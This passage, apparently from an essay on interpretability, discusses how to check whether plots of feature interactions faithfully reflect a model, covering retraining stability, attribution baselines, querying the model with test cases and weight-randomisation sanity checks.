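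In French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. A heatmap from the first model alone would not have shown this difference. The method also requires a minimum strength, because two models can share a pattern too weak to matter. On synthetic benchmarks, it found 91% of the interactions large enough to matter and no false ones, while a competing method, DIAMOND, found 45%.

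Retraining tests whether an interaction is stable, not whether the picture is faithful. The interaction between age and region was in the first model and would affect premiums if an insurer used that model. It is also unclear whether seeing the uncertainty would make readers more careful, because neither Kaur's teams nor Kaufman's varied whether readers saw it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that feature scores are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of baseline alone can change the scores substantially, as it did for Archipelago on the identity rule.

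Readers may not understand the baseline even when it is stated, as the tutorials in the 2020 study show. A caption such as "compared with an applicant who has a long credit history and small debts" is probably more useful to a loan officer than "baseline: (0, 0)".

The most direct check is to use the picture to predict what the model will do, then query the model. Suppose a lender's network plot shows an AND between short credit history and large debts, as its loan officers expected, so that only applicants with both problems are penalized. The model instead uses OR, applying the same penalty for either problem or both. For an applicant with both, the plot predicts that paying off the debts will remove the whole penalty, but one query shows that the penalty stays the same. In the Titanic example, changing the age to 70 and running the model again would have exposed the mistake just as quickly.

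Madsen and colleagues define an explanation as faithful only for a stated set of changes. A reviewer should therefore choose the cases and the changes before seeing the picture, and include changes to both features together. If a display gives wrong predictions for one case in ten, 20 randomly chosen checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. A single successful check is much weaker evidence, and checks on unrealistic inputs may reveal only how the model behaves on such inputs.

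Weight randomisation is now an established test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists several versions, including one that averages over noisy inputs to make the comparison more stable. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, compares a trained model with five randomised ones. In its case study of Hurricane Laura, the randomised models' explanations resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. Comparing the randomised models with each other shows how much similarity to expect when a model has learned nothing.

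Randomising a model's weights will nearly always change the numbers behind a display that uses only inputs and outputs, but the drawing may still look convincing. If the software gives the highest score the thickest line, even a random network will appear to have a strong interaction. The H-statistic's weakness on nearly flat heatmaps can make this worse. Plotting the real and randomised models on the same scale would reveal the problem. A reviewer who cannot change the weights can ask the developer to retrain the model on shuffled targets, as in the PINT test for regional plots.

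An unfaithful display can pass this test. For example, a display that reversed the sign of every interaction would show each AND as an OR, but it would still change when the model changed, so it would pass.
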